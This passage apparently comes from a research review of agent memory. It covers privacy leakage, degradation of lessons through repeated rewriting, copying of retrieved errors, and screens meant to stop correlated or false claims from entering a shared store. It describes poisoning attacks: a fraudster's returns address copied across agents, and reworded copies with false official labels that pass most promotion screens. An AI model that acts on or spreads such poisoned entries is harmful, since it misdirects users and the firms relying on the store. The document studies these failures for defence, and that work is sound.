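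The gain seemed largest for tools with at least 20 recorded uses. The noise makes a tool with one or two uses hard to distinguish from an unused one, so such a tool may get no examples. In the paper's illustration, several clinics' agents get better at finding a popular tool for laboratory results, but they still have to rely on documentation to find a rarely used allergy registry. Tools with no recorded uses did about two points worse than with documentation alone, though this estimate is uncertain.

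The privacy guarantee is also weak by the standard of the table above. An ε of 4 allows a factor of about 55 for each record, and the guarantee doesn't cover a user who contributes many records. For a user with ten records, the factor would be e^40, which is too large to offer any practical protection. The benchmark also used noise that anyone could reproduce, so it tested the method's usefulness but didn't make its outputs private.

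Kim and colleagues apply differential privacy inside one user's memory. In their example, a meal-planning app repeatedly asks a user's agent for advice and could infer from the answers that the user has diabetes. Their system, DP-MemView, keeps the memory away from the model that writes the answers. It randomly selects an instruction from a fixed public list, favouring those that suit the user. One such instruction is to give advice that takes blood sugar into account. Each sensitive attribute has a privacy budget, and every selection that might reveal the attribute uses part of it. When a budget runs out, the system uses a generic instruction.

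With a total budget of 2, the app's odds can change by a factor of at most e^2, or about 7.4, however many questions it asks. A classifier used 16 answers by Qwen2.5-7B to predict whether the user had a sensitive attribute. It scored 0.84 when the model read the raw memory and 0.49 with DP-MemView, where 0.5 means guessing. The answers were almost as well tailored to the user with DP-MemView (0.51) as with the raw memory (0.52). Without the cap on the total budget, the 16 answers used 5.33, which allows a factor of about 206.

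This is a good result for personalisation, but the design couldn't carry Alder's fix to Cedar. Memories can only influence the choice among instructions already on the public list, and a new fix wouldn't be there. The guarantee also requires someone to identify in advance every memory that might reveal a sensitive attribute, alone or in combination. The cases where separate sessions together reveal a secret show how hard that could be.

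*Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) uses differential privacy to decide which memories an agent keeps, and its basic guarantee covers one memory at a time. *MemPrivacy* (2026) instead replaces private values with placeholders before they leave the user's device, then restores them when the reply comes back. It takes this approach because formal methods often don't fit easily into memory systems, or they hide information that the task needs. Placeholders could hide Alder's name and bank details, but they wouldn't remove a rounding step from a script.

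The joint limit on leakage and poisoning requires limiting each user's total influence on a shared store of lessons, which none of these systems does. A developer could apply differential privacy only to common lessons and have a person review the rare ones. Alder's fix would then reach Cedar at full strength, but Cedar's protection would depend on how carefully the reviewer checked it.

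## How memory degrades through its own updates

Agents condense the cases they collect into lessons and keep rewriting the lessons they already have. These updates can leave an agent worse off than one with no memory at all. This can happen even under conditions where supporters of pooling would expect the support agent's memory to improve with every case: nobody attacks it, no firm has secrets, and every stored fix has really worked.

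### Forgetting in networks and in text

Researchers who train neural networks have long faced a similar problem. A system that keeps learning needs plasticity, the ability to take in new things, and stability, the ability to keep what it already knows. Increasing one tends to reduce the other. In catastrophic forgetting, a network learns a second task by changing the weights that solved the first, and so loses the first skill. Ding and colleagues trace the finding to a 1989 paper by McCloskey and Cohen. The standard remedies are to keep training on the old tasks or to limit how much the weights can change.

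The theory of complementary learning systems, which McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly set out in 1995, holds that people have a fast memory store for individual episodes and a slow one that extracts what many episodes have in common. Because the stores are separate, one odd event can't overwrite general knowledge. An agent could copy this design by keeping its raw episodes apart from the lessons it draws from them.

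Text memory faces the same trade-off, but through a different mechanism. Adding a note about returns doesn't change a note about exports, so an agent can learn new things without erasing old ones. Ding and colleagues point out that interference can still occur at retrieval, where entries that help with recent tasks make older ones harder to use. It can also occur when a model rewrites the store, because the model may alter entries unrelated to the latest case.

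### Faulty lessons from useful episodes

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how repeated rewriting affects memory. It used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a benchmark in which a solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. The puzzle generator combines six ways of selecting objects in a grid, such as taking the largest, with seven operations on them, such as changing their colour, so the researchers always knew which puzzles belonged together.

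One experiment used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model went through them one at a time and, given the correct solution to each, updated the lessons in its memory. After ten rounds, it used those lessons to attempt the same 19 puzzles and solved only 10 (52.6%). When it instead wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions in one pass, it solved 18.

The contrast is weaker over repeated runs, where accuracy averaged 55.8% with one-at-a-time updates and 70.0% with a single pass over ten runs, so the single pass also lowered accuracy considerably. The starting figure of 100% is also too high, because the researchers chose puzzles the model had just solved, and models often fail when they repeat a task. On a broader set of 33 puzzles, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 58.5% of attempts without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten.

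A loss of 20 percentage points is probably a fairer estimate than 47, but it is still large, and bad luck can't explain it. After ten rounds, 13 of the 33 puzzles went unsolved in all ten runs. If the model still had an even chance of solving a puzzle, it would fail ten times in a row only about once in 1,000.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues let the coding agent OpenCode inspect, revise and delete its own memory over 400 steps. The table shows its accuracy on 50 puzzles.

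| Model | Without memory | At its peak | Step of the peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 32 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 64 | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 64 | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 128 | 18% |

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek ended worse than they were without memory, GLM ended where it began, and Claude kept 8 of the 18 points it had gained. The falls from the peak are probably overstated, because one puzzle is worth two points and the best of several noisy scores is usually a lucky one. The same caution applies to a wider test of seven memory systems, each of which fell from its peak in at least one setting.

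The decline also appears outside puzzles. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent scored 0.64 with lessons drawn from 8 past attempts and 0.20 with lessons from 128, which was no better than having no memory. The amount of text doesn't seem to be the cause, since padding the puzzle prompts to about 790,000 tokens lowered scores by fewer than four points.

### Keeping the episodes instead

Zhang and colleagues also tested agents with the stored puzzles and their correct code, instead of lessons drawn from them. Over ten runs on the puzzles, GPT-5.4 averaged 38.6% without memory and 43.2% with lessons it had updated for 400 steps. It averaged 76.6% with the stored puzzles and code, so the lessons had lost most of the useful information in those examples.

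The gap was similar in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 51.6% of the time without memory and 91.1% with a separate record of each past attempt. Three systems that merge attempts into lessons reached between 57.1% and 75.3%. A model had already condensed each of the separate records, so the result is evidence against merging attempts more than against summarising a single attempt.

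Merged lessons sometimes outperformed separate records. On AppWorld with Claude Haiku 4.5, ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, scored 74%, while the best store of separate records scored 70%.

Letting the model decide when to consolidate helps less than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports that agents with this choice were twice as accurate as agents forced to consolidate every time. In the ten repeated runs, GPT-5.4 scored 49.0% with the choice and 43.2% with forced consolidation when it updated after each puzzle, but it scored lower with the choice than with forced consolidation when it updated after every 8 or 32 puzzles.

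### Why the lessons go wrong

Zhang and colleagues identify three kinds of error in the lessons. One is that the model sometimes groups experiences that don't belong together. If one firm's export fails because of old exchange rates and another's because of an expired password, the model might merge them into a lesson to clear the exchange-rate table and reset the password whenever an export fails.

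The model also drops the conditions under which a lesson holds. In one run, after ten passes over 19 puzzles of six kinds, memory contained a single lesson, which was to find a large frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out whatever was inside. A later puzzle only required the solver to erase the objects of one colour. GPT-5.4 solved it on all ten test grids without memory. With the lesson, it looked for a frame and solved none.

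When experience is too narrow, the lessons capture details of the particular cases instead of the method for solving them. After repeated memory updates on one kind of puzzle, the model still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

Some lessons have no basis at all. When the researchers included failed attempts in the material, GPT-5.4 turned a recurring bug in the failed code into a rule about shifting the strokes of letter-like shapes, although none of the puzzles used such a rule.

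Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could see or change as it updated its memory after each puzzle, to find out which part of the update process degrades the memory.

| What the model could do | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite earlier lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, with earlier ones in view | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
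| Keep the episodes, with no lessons | 76.6% |

The paper attributes the decline to information lost when the model first condenses an episode, earlier lessons influencing new ones, and rewriting. It calls rewriting the most damaging, but the table doesn't clearly support that. Forbidding rewriting gained 6.8 points, and hiding the earlier lessons gained another 20. The paper gives no run-to-run variation for the three middle rows, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain.

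Hiding earlier lessons from the model is impractical because the model then can't avoid adding duplicates, and when it processed eight puzzles at a time, the store outgrew the context window. Letting the model add and delete lessons but not rewrite them is more practical, and this did well at both batch sizes.

Even a very small loss at the first step can matter. In *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026) studied notes that turn "I am working at Corvida" into "The user works at Corvida", which drops the hint that the job may be temporary. Three models dropped the hint in 210 of 381 matched pairs of statements and never made the opposite change. GLM-5.2 later acted without checking with the user on 64% of the "works" notes and 40% of the "is working" notes. Other models that read the notes showed a smaller gap, no gap, or the reverse.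 Similar rewriting can also hide that a fact came from an untrusted web page.

These errors differ from catastrophic forgetting in ways that affect the remedy. They occur even when the tasks never change. They also get worse when the model consolidates different kinds of task together, whereas mixing old and new tasks normally protects a network from forgetting. Besides losing old knowledge, the store fills with confident statements that were never true. Zhang and colleagues add that one-at-a-time updates do worse than a single pass over the same evidence, but this is a weaker distinction because networks also do worse when they learn tasks in sequence.

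### Agents copy what they retrieve

An agent's mistakes can multiply even if it never changes an existing record. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents, mostly running GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on networked devices. Each retrieved similar past tasks and its own outputs for them as examples to follow.

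The more a retrieved task resembled the new one, the more the agent's output resembled the output stored with that task. The paper calls this experience-following. It helps when the stored output was right, but when it was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake and may then save it as another example. Errors can grow this way within a single agent, and they can also grow when agents cite one another.

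A simple model shows how this can help or hurt. Let c be the chance that the agent copies a retrieved record, x the share of records that are wrong, m the chance that it misapplies a correct record, and e₀ its error rate when it works alone. If copying a wrong record always produces a wrong output, the agent's error rate is

e = c[x + (1 − x)m] + (1 − c)e₀

Suppose c is 0.9, m is 5% and e₀ is 20%. If the memory contains only correct records, x is 0 and the error rate is 6.5%, about a third of the agent's error rate without memory. If the agent stores everything it does, the share of wrong records moves towards the agent's error rate until both settle at about 45%. Copying from memory can therefore make the agent much more or much less accurate, depending on what it stores.

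Xiong and colleagues found a similar pattern in all three agents. The table shows accuracy for the hospital and network agents. For the driving agent, it shows the share of planned paths that came close enough to the correct one.

| What the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
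| Outputs that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| The same, deleting records the model scored badly | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Outputs that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, deleting records that led to bad outputs | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

Both deletion rules remove a record if the agent has retrieved it several times and the resulting outputs have scored poorly on average. Many of the deleted records had looked relevant to a new task but had not led to a similar output. The rule helped all three agents when the scores were reliable, but it hurt two of them when the scores came from a language model, probably because the model discarded good examples.

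Another test supports the idea that stored errors spread. The researchers let the driving agent retrieve the same past tasks but replaced its own outputs with correct ones. Performance improved, and the improvement grew over time for the agents that had stored everything or relied on a language model's approval.

An agent may need only a small memory. When Xiong and colleagues deleted rarely used records as well as unhelpful ones, the hospital agent scored 42.9% with 248 records, compared with 38.9% with about 1,000.

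The paper calls its strict filter human evaluation, but the researchers simulated the human by checking outputs against known answers, which the support agent would seldom have. The study also didn't test an agent without memory, so it can't show whether the worst stores were worse than having no memory.

### When the grader is biased

Even a reliable-looking score can carry a bias into memory. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) tested whether an evaluator's bias toward long answers could reach later agents that the evaluator never scored. One agent wrote four answers to each question, and the system stored the one the biased evaluator scored highest. A second agent then answered new questions using either this memory or one built with an unbiased evaluator.

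Liu measured the distance between the distributions of evaluator scores for the two sets of answers, where 0 would mean no contamination had spread. With DeepSeek V4-Chat, the distance was 13.18 when storage lost no information and 2.03 when a model summarised the memories first. Consolidation therefore reduced this kind of contamination, presumably because summaries shorten long answers.

The distance was 0 with the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro and with Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Liu ran the Claude test only once. A preference for answers that cite authorities didn't spread in any of 15 controlled runs. The abstract gives a distance of 11.45 for that preference, but the figure comes from one exploratory run that Liu couldn't reproduce.

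This evidence is thin. The stored answers averaged 298 words with the biased evaluator and 290 with the unbiased one, so there was little bias to pass on. That may be because Liu turned off the randomness in the model's writing, which would tend to make the four candidates alike. A distance of 13.18 is also hard to interpret because the paper defines scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The study suggests that perfect records aren't a complete defence, since an accurate record of a biased choice is still biased, but it doesn't show that current models have this problem.

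### Checking a lesson against its episode

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, built WikiTrace, which follows the two-store design. It extracts up to three lessons from each past attempt, links them to the unedited record, and never rewrites the lessons or the record. The agent starts with all the lessons and is instructed to open the record behind a lesson if the lesson lacks a necessary detail, conflicts with another, or comes from a failed attempt.

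Lee and colleagues measured benefit and harm separately:

Gain = P(M = 1 | B = 0)

Regression = P(M = 0 | B = 1)

B is 1 if the agent solved a task in at least two of three runs without memory, and M is 1 if it solved the task with memory. Gain is therefore the chance that the agent with memory solves a task it usually fails without memory, and regression is the chance that the agent with memory fails a task it usually solves without it.

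Across eight sets of tasks, the average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the lessons and their records. Regression was 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with both. When the researchers reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved. Counting every new failure as damage from memory will therefore exaggerate the damage. Among 355 failures that Lee and colleagues examined from five memory systems, a model judge traced only 52% to a stored item.

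Access to the records raised the cost per task by 17%. The agent opened them in 22% of runs on easy tasks in simulated worlds and 44% on hard ones. WikiTrace puts every lesson in the prompt, which can't continue indefinitely. Its memory also stayed fixed during the tests, so the results don't show how well it would work over hundreds of updates.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) also favours simple storage, though less decisively. It compared each system's score on a series of related tasks with its own score when it started every task afresh, and expressed the difference as a share of the improvement still possible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4% when it kept its plain history in the context window and 18.2% when it kept a notepad. GPT-5.4, however, gained 20.1% with plain history and 20.2% with the memory service Mem0, with wide margins of error.

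Asawa and colleagues also measured stability and plasticity separately, using the gain on the first task after conditions changed and the gain on later tasks under the same conditions. Claude's notepad was the most stable system but adapted less well to new information. Plain history with GPT-5.4 adapted but showed almost no stability, so neither way of storing experience removed the trade-off between stability and plasticity.

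Some studies find that ongoing updates help. In *SCLATE* (2026), agents performed better with every memory system than without memory over 30 simulated workdays, although no system was best for every model. *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2026) reports that updating a graph of memories after each retrieval added 2.13 points on a test of recall from long conversations. Such updates may be better suited to recalling what somebody said than to learning general methods. Thirty workdays may also be too short for a decline to appear.

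### What this means for a shared store

The safest policy on this evidence is to keep the episodes, write lessons late and from one kind of task at a time, and regularly compare the agent with one that has no memory. When GPT-5.4 consolidated 32 puzzles at once instead of one at a time, its accuracy after 400 steps rose from 43.2% to 59.0%, still well below the 76.6% it reached with the episodes themselves.

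This evidence favours some forms of pooling over others. SkillClaw waits until night, then groups sessions by the skill they used, which fits the evidence fairly well. ShareMem edits its store after individual sessions, which looks riskier. Its edited store outperformed one that only grew, but its editor could delete lessons as well as rewrite them, and deletion may account for much of the benefit.

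Keeping episodes is harder when users don't share them. If Cedar's agent doubts a lesson about failed exports, the best check is to open the record of Alder's session and see which version of the program Alder was running, but that record may also mention the sale of the company. The software company could instead store the version number and a few other conditions with each lesson. Somebody would have to know in advance which conditions matter, though, and lessons go wrong partly because models misjudge this.

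## Whether a screen can tell independent evidence from repetition

A developer who doesn't want to rely on one agent's judgement can wait until several agents report the same thing before promoting it. Many promotion policies work this way, but they fail when the agents are repeating one another.

Suppose Birch's agent saves the fraudster's returns address as a provisional entry that other firms' agents can read. Four of those agents read it while preparing returns, and each saves its own note that the supplier accepts parcels there. A rule that promotes any claim that three agents support would promote the address, although all five reports come from one web page.

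Suppose that an address is as likely to be true as false before anyone reports it, and that agents are four times as likely to report a true address as a false one. One report raises the probability that the address is true to 80%. Five independent reports would multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024, and raise the probability to 99.9%. But if four of the five are copies, they add no information, so the correct figure is still 80%, well below the 95.2% threshold from the earlier example. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) shows in its calculations that as reports from one source multiplied, an estimate that assumed independence became increasingly overconfident, while one that allowed for the shared source stayed close to correct.

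Language models can mistake repetition for independent evidence even when they are told that the reports share a source. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) asked models to judge false claims about invented people. Without any report, they accepted at most 1% of the claims. Two locally run models accepted far more when the number of reports and outlets rose from one to three, and they ignored a note that the reports shared one source. Gemini 2.5 Pro did take such notes into account. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites two other studies in which models did not always use clues about where evidence came from, even when they recognised them.

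### Finding copies by their mistakes

Database researchers Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava studied this problem in 2009. Their paper, *Integrating Conflicting Data*, proposed a way to work out which of several conflicting values is true when some sources copy from others. In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. One source is right about everyone, but two others copy from a third, inaccurate source, so a majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong.

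Their method, now called copy-aware truth discovery, looks for shared mistakes. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so independent sources often agree on the truth but rarely on the same error. Let ε be the chance that a source is wrong, n the number of possible wrong answers, and c the chance that a copier copies a particular value. Two sources give the same wrong answer with probability

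ε²/n if they are independent, and

cε + (1 − c)ε²/n if one copies from the other.

With the settings that Dong and colleagues used on real data (ε = 0.2, n = 100 and c = 0.8), the probability of a shared error is 0.04% without copying and about 16% with it. Copying therefore makes a shared error 400 times as likely, but a shared correct answer only 1.2 times as likely. The method combines this evidence across all the items that two sources both cover and gives probable copiers less weight. It then re-estimates which answers are true and repeats the process until the results settle.

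In a test on book listings from 877 online shops, a majority vote found the correct authors for 71 of 100 books. Discounting copies raised this to 83, and also accounting for the shops' accuracy and the similarity of their answers raised it to 89. In a simulation with 25 other sources, 1,000 sources that copied everything from one another couldn't make the method accept a false value, but six could if each copied only half of its other answers.

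Agent memory often gives this method too little data. The five agents in the example may have only one address in common, so there is no pattern of shared mistakes to find. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) adds that the principle doesn't work when sources copy from a good source. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, explain that the method also assumes that two sources never copy from each other. Agents with a shared store can copy from each other constantly. Breaking this assumption may matter less, since copying in both directions barely changed the results of the 2009 simulations.

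### Counting sources before promotion

An agent store can record some of the copying instead of inferring it. GovMem, the system that sends doubtful candidates to a human reviewer, uses such records in four steps:

1. It groups similar observations into one candidate and keeps the provenance of each.
2. It estimates how much independent support the candidate has. Observations that share a prompt, a tool, an earlier event or intermediate text don't count as separate votes.
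3. It looks for evidence against the claim and checks where the claim applies.
4. It promotes the candidate, rejects it or sends it to a person.

Qi and colleagues tested this on 120 candidates from their own project's records, 67 of which human labellers considered safe to promote. The table gives the number of candidates each rule promoted, calculated from the published rates. The false promotion rate here is the share of promoted entries that were bad.

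| Rule | Good entries promoted | Bad entries promoted | False promotion rate | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count different sources and check scope | 66 | 39 | 37.1% | 4% |
| GovMem | 30 | 1 | 3.2% | 69% |
| Send all correlated evidence to a person | 59 | 2 | 3.3% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 65 | 7 | 9.7% | 38% |

GovMem avoided bad promotions mainly by leaving most decisions to people. The simpler rule in the third row promoted almost twice as many good entries with 24 fewer reviews, but it also promoted one more bad entry. GPT-5.5 needed even less help from people, but only 90.3% of the entries it promoted were good. That share would be too low if a bad entry did 20 times as much harm as a good one did good.

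These rates are uncertain. On the 35 candidates that Qi and colleagues held back for testing, GovMem's false promotion rate was 11.1% (confidence interval 0% to 37.5%). The labels also favoured rules that check for dependence, because labellers could approve a candidate only if its support was independent or someone had explicitly verified it. An unverified claim supported only by five copied reports would therefore have counted as bad even if it was true.

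The results were much worse on the public records of two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands. Reviewers examined 133 candidates and found none safe to promote automatically. They rejected 114 and wanted further review of the other 19. Of the 72 candidates that GovMem's rule had promoted, they rejected 55 and wanted further review of 17. They rejected all 11 candidates that had passed a separate verification check. The supposed verification was usually routine output from a testing tool, a list of files, or the agent's own account of its debugging.

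Qi and colleagues deliberately selected suspicious and borderline cases, so the result doesn't mean that every promotion from such records would be bad. The two reviewers also agreed on only 58.6% of labels at first, although they didn't both approve any candidate. Still, the result shows that correlated evidence isn't the only problem, because many candidates contained no reusable lesson and counting sources better couldn't have fixed that.

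### Testing screens in a working team

The GovMem study measured decisions to promote entries but not their later effects. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both with the Correlated Promotion Benchmark.

Six agents work together for six rounds in each invented scenario. In one scenario, two sources disagree about who has become head of a county board, and an official record settles the matter two rounds later. Agents read their assigned sources and the shared store, then propose claims. They must list the sources and shared entries behind each claim. A promotion policy determines which claims enter the store, where every agent can read them from the next round.

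The researchers fix in advance which sources copy from which, and the store logs every read. At the end, a consumer, which is another instance of the model that runs the agents, answers a question using only the store. The policy has no access to the true copying relationships or to whether a claim is true, so the benchmark can test how well it works without that information.

The table compares four types of policy, each tested in 100 configurations per model. Majority voting here promotes a claim if a cited source supports it and nothing visible contradicts it. The independent-source rule removes near-duplicates and then requires two sources. The source-type rule accepts recent claims from authoritative sources if nothing contradicts them. The model columns give the percentage of false candidates admitted, followed by the percentage of true candidates admitted. The last two columns give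 the range across the models.

| Policy | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Claude Opus 5 | Consumer gave false answer | Consumer gave true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote everything | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | 100 / 96 | 65 / 46 | 11 / 10 | 67 / 53 | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Model as judge | 100 / 100 | 99 / 98 | 33 / 32 | 47 / 44 | 19–45% | 40–78% |
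| Independent sources | 31 / 13 | 26 / 12 | 12 / 5 | 25 / 11 | 11–18% | 17% |
| Source type | 16 / 48 | 15 / 46 | 14 / 13 | 12 / 35 | 6–9% | 58–65% |

A screen improves the mix of entries only if it admits a larger share of true candidates than of false ones. Majority voting and model judges never did this. The independent-source rule admitted false candidates at more than twice the rate of true ones, so it reduced false answers mostly by leaving the store nearly empty. Only the source-type rule clearly separated true candidates from false ones, and it did so with three of the four models.

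These shares depend on the mix of scenarios and on how often agents repeat themselves. When everything was promoted, Llama's agents produced about seven false candidates per configuration, compared with fewer than one for the other models. Majority voting rejected 89% of Llama's false candidates, but it reduced the consumer's reads with a false entry available by only 2% compared with promoting everything. Agents often repeated the same false address, and a single admitted copy was enough to make it available.

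Li and colleagues also tested parts of two published systems. Mem0, a memory service, merges similar entries as it writes them. With no other screen, it rejected no false candidates, and the consumer gave false answers in 32% to 51% of configurations. Merging five copies of the false returns address still leaves one, which is enough to misdirect a parcel.

A-MemGuard, a defence against memory poisoning, checks whether a candidate is consistent with its cited sources and with similar entries. It rejected 18% of false candidates with Llama and at most 1% with the other models. With Claude, it withheld about a third of the true candidates and none of the false ones. The false claims passed because their sources contained supporting text, which is also why the fraudster's address would pass ConsistencyGate.

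### What happens after a false entry gets in

When the store contained one false entry and no true entry contradicting it, the consumer repeated the falsehood in 97% to 99% of probes, depending on the model. This was partly by design, because the consumer was instructed to use only the shared store. It could answer "unknown", and always did when the store was empty, but it had no other source to check the entry against. Birch's agent would be in a similar position, since its store has no correct returns address.

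A competing true entry helped considerably. The consumer then gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 probes, and gave both answers in another 46. When at least three false entries competed with one true entry, it gave only the false answer in 42% of just 24 cases. All the probes with competing entries came from one kind of scenario, in which an authoritative source later confirmed the truth.

In another test, Li and colleagues measured how much harm the agents did by repeating what they read. They promoted everything but stopped the agents from reading the shared store. Claude's agents then produced 2.2 candidates per configuration instead of 8.3, so most of their earlier candidates had come after reading the store. But the number of false entries written fell only from 28 to 27. Repetition had made falsehoods look better supported without creating many new ones. The experiment didn't test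 whether this extra agreement would cause a policy that counts supporters to accept more falsehoods, which is the danger in the returns-address example.

### Rewording, false labels and true lineage

Li and colleagues tested what each policy relied on by giving one agent a false source and a copy of it in the same round. The copy was either exact or reworded, and some reworded copies carried a false label that made them look like official records. The table shows how often the consumer later gave the false answer. The policies in the last two rows ran only with Qwen and Claude.

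| Policy | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy with official label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote everything | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| Majority vote | 88% | 85% | 78% |
| Model as judge | 63% | 67% | 73% |
| Independent sources | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| Copy-aware truth discovery | 0% | 65% | 72% |
| Source type | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Group copies by meaning | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| Group copies by true lineage | 0% | 0% | 0% |

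The policies that looked for similar text, including a version of the 2009 method, failed when the text was reworded. The source-type rule still worked after rewording but failed when the label was false, so its success in the main test depended on the labels usually being accurate. A system could protect the labels by having its own software assign them, but it would still have to decide which sources to trust for a supplier's address.

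The policy with true lineage looks perfect in this table because every second source is a copy. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the test with true claims and with independent sources. Given true lineage, the policy rejected every claim whose second source was a copy, even when the claim was true. When the second source was independent, it admitted 95% of false claims and 90% of true ones. The policy could use lineage to determine whether two sources were independent, but not whether they were right. Two independent sources can both be wrong, and Alder was right about its export even though it was the only source.

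A screen could probably make better use of the information it already has. In a separate test on 400 fixed cases, simple statistical models trained on earlier cases chose the benchmark's preferred action about 65% of the time, compared with 36.8% for the best hand-written rule. But the preferred action depended on having two independent sources, so these scores don't measure how well the models could recognise truth.

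Another approach is to discount copies when an agent reads the store. *Beyond Memory Majority* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents CAMA, which sorts retrieved entries into groups that seem to share evidence, so that extra copies in one group don't add votes. If the groups provide too little independent support, CAMA searches again or traces entries back to their sources.

In one set of tests, copies of a wrong answer outnumbered the evidence for the right one. CAMA found the right answer in 71.2% of cases, compared with 33.5% for majority voting. Its accuracy fell to 63.4% when it didn't use provenance to guide the grouping, and to 48.2% without grouping. The researchers created the copies by paraphrasing and summarising, and trained CAMA on similar examples, so it might do less well on copies that arise in ordinary use.

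### Agreement without copying

Agents can also make the same mistake without copying. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system in use at IBM that merges similar lessons and counts how many support each guideline. One well-supported guideline was to keep loading pages of results until a page contained fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and missed the rest. Several task attempts had led to the same bad advice. The researchers had to correct it by hand because the count measured how often a lesson appeared, not whether it was right.

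Waiting for a second report also loses useful lessons. Of the 191 guidelines that the system wrote for DeepSeek-V3.2, 144 each came from a single lesson. The 47 with more support alone raised the share of tasks completed by 5.9 percentage points, while the full set raised it by 9.5. The difference is about six tasks, only slightly more than Jayaram and colleagues would attribute to noise. Still, it suggests that rare lessons like Alder's fix have some value.

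Using several models as judges doesn't solve the problem either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five models with two prompts each. The correlation was 0.21, so the panel was worth about 3.5 independent judges. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth fewer than five. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) got a similar result, with nine judges worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items.

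More capable models made fewer errors but shared more of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models to a larger panel of frontier models raised its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges. The expanded panel's majority vote was still less accurate than that of the three strong models, at 91.5% compared with 93.3%, so the added independence didn't make up for the weaker models' lower accuracy.

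### What the store would have to record

A record of copied text wouldn't reveal these shared errors. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that agents that share a model family, a document collection or a tool may provide much less independent information than their number suggests. A store would therefore need to record each report's original source, the model, prompt and tools used, and which shared entries the agent had read before writing it. GovMem's second step could then group reports that share any of these.

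The system should collect as much provenance as possible itself. In the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, Qwen's agents were told to declare any shared entry that a claim relied on, but declared none for the 78 claims they made in the basic scenarios. The store's log recorded what they read but not what they used. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) also describes the opposite problem, that provenance supplied by the writer may omit earlier evidence that supports a valid memory.

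Consolidation must also preserve these records. An early version of Jayaram and colleagues' system silently dropped the support counts when it merged lessons, and its first method of counting support could count one lesson twice. They now test automatically that each merge leaves the total support unchanged. This prevents accidental changes to the count, but the total would still be misleading if several of the original lessons came from one source.

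A store should also distinguish repeating a claim from testing it. If Cedar's agent reads Alder's fix, applies it and sees the export run, the fix came from Alder but the successful result is new evidence. A screen that treated Cedar's report as a copy would discard that evidence. Dong and colleagues similarly noted that a website may verify some of what it copies. The record would need to include what the agent did, what happened and conditions such as the program's version, so that the system could tell a successful repair from a restatement of the instructions.

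Keeping the reasons for an entry can also reduce later verification. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) tested agents that recorded what each stored verdict depended on and consulted that record before relying on the verdict. These agents were nearly as safe as agents that checked everything and made 37% fewer verification calls, as long as the writer had recorded the reasons.

Even complete records in the store can't show all the copying that happens outside it. If the fraudster put the same returns address on five websites under different names, the store would correctly record five different pages. The 2009 method might detect the connection if the sites shared enough other mistakes. Otherwise, the address would seem to have five independent sources until somebody called the supplier.

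## What recommender systems show about feedback loops and manipulation

A recommender system, such as the software that suggests films on a streaming service, pools the behaviour of strangers much as a shared memory store pools lessons from their agents. The system can distort its own evidence by accident, and people with something to sell can distort it on purpose. Online shops had to deal with fake supporters long before agents had memories. The recommender studies did not test agent memory, so applying their results to a memory store is always an inference, and the examples involving a memory store are invented.

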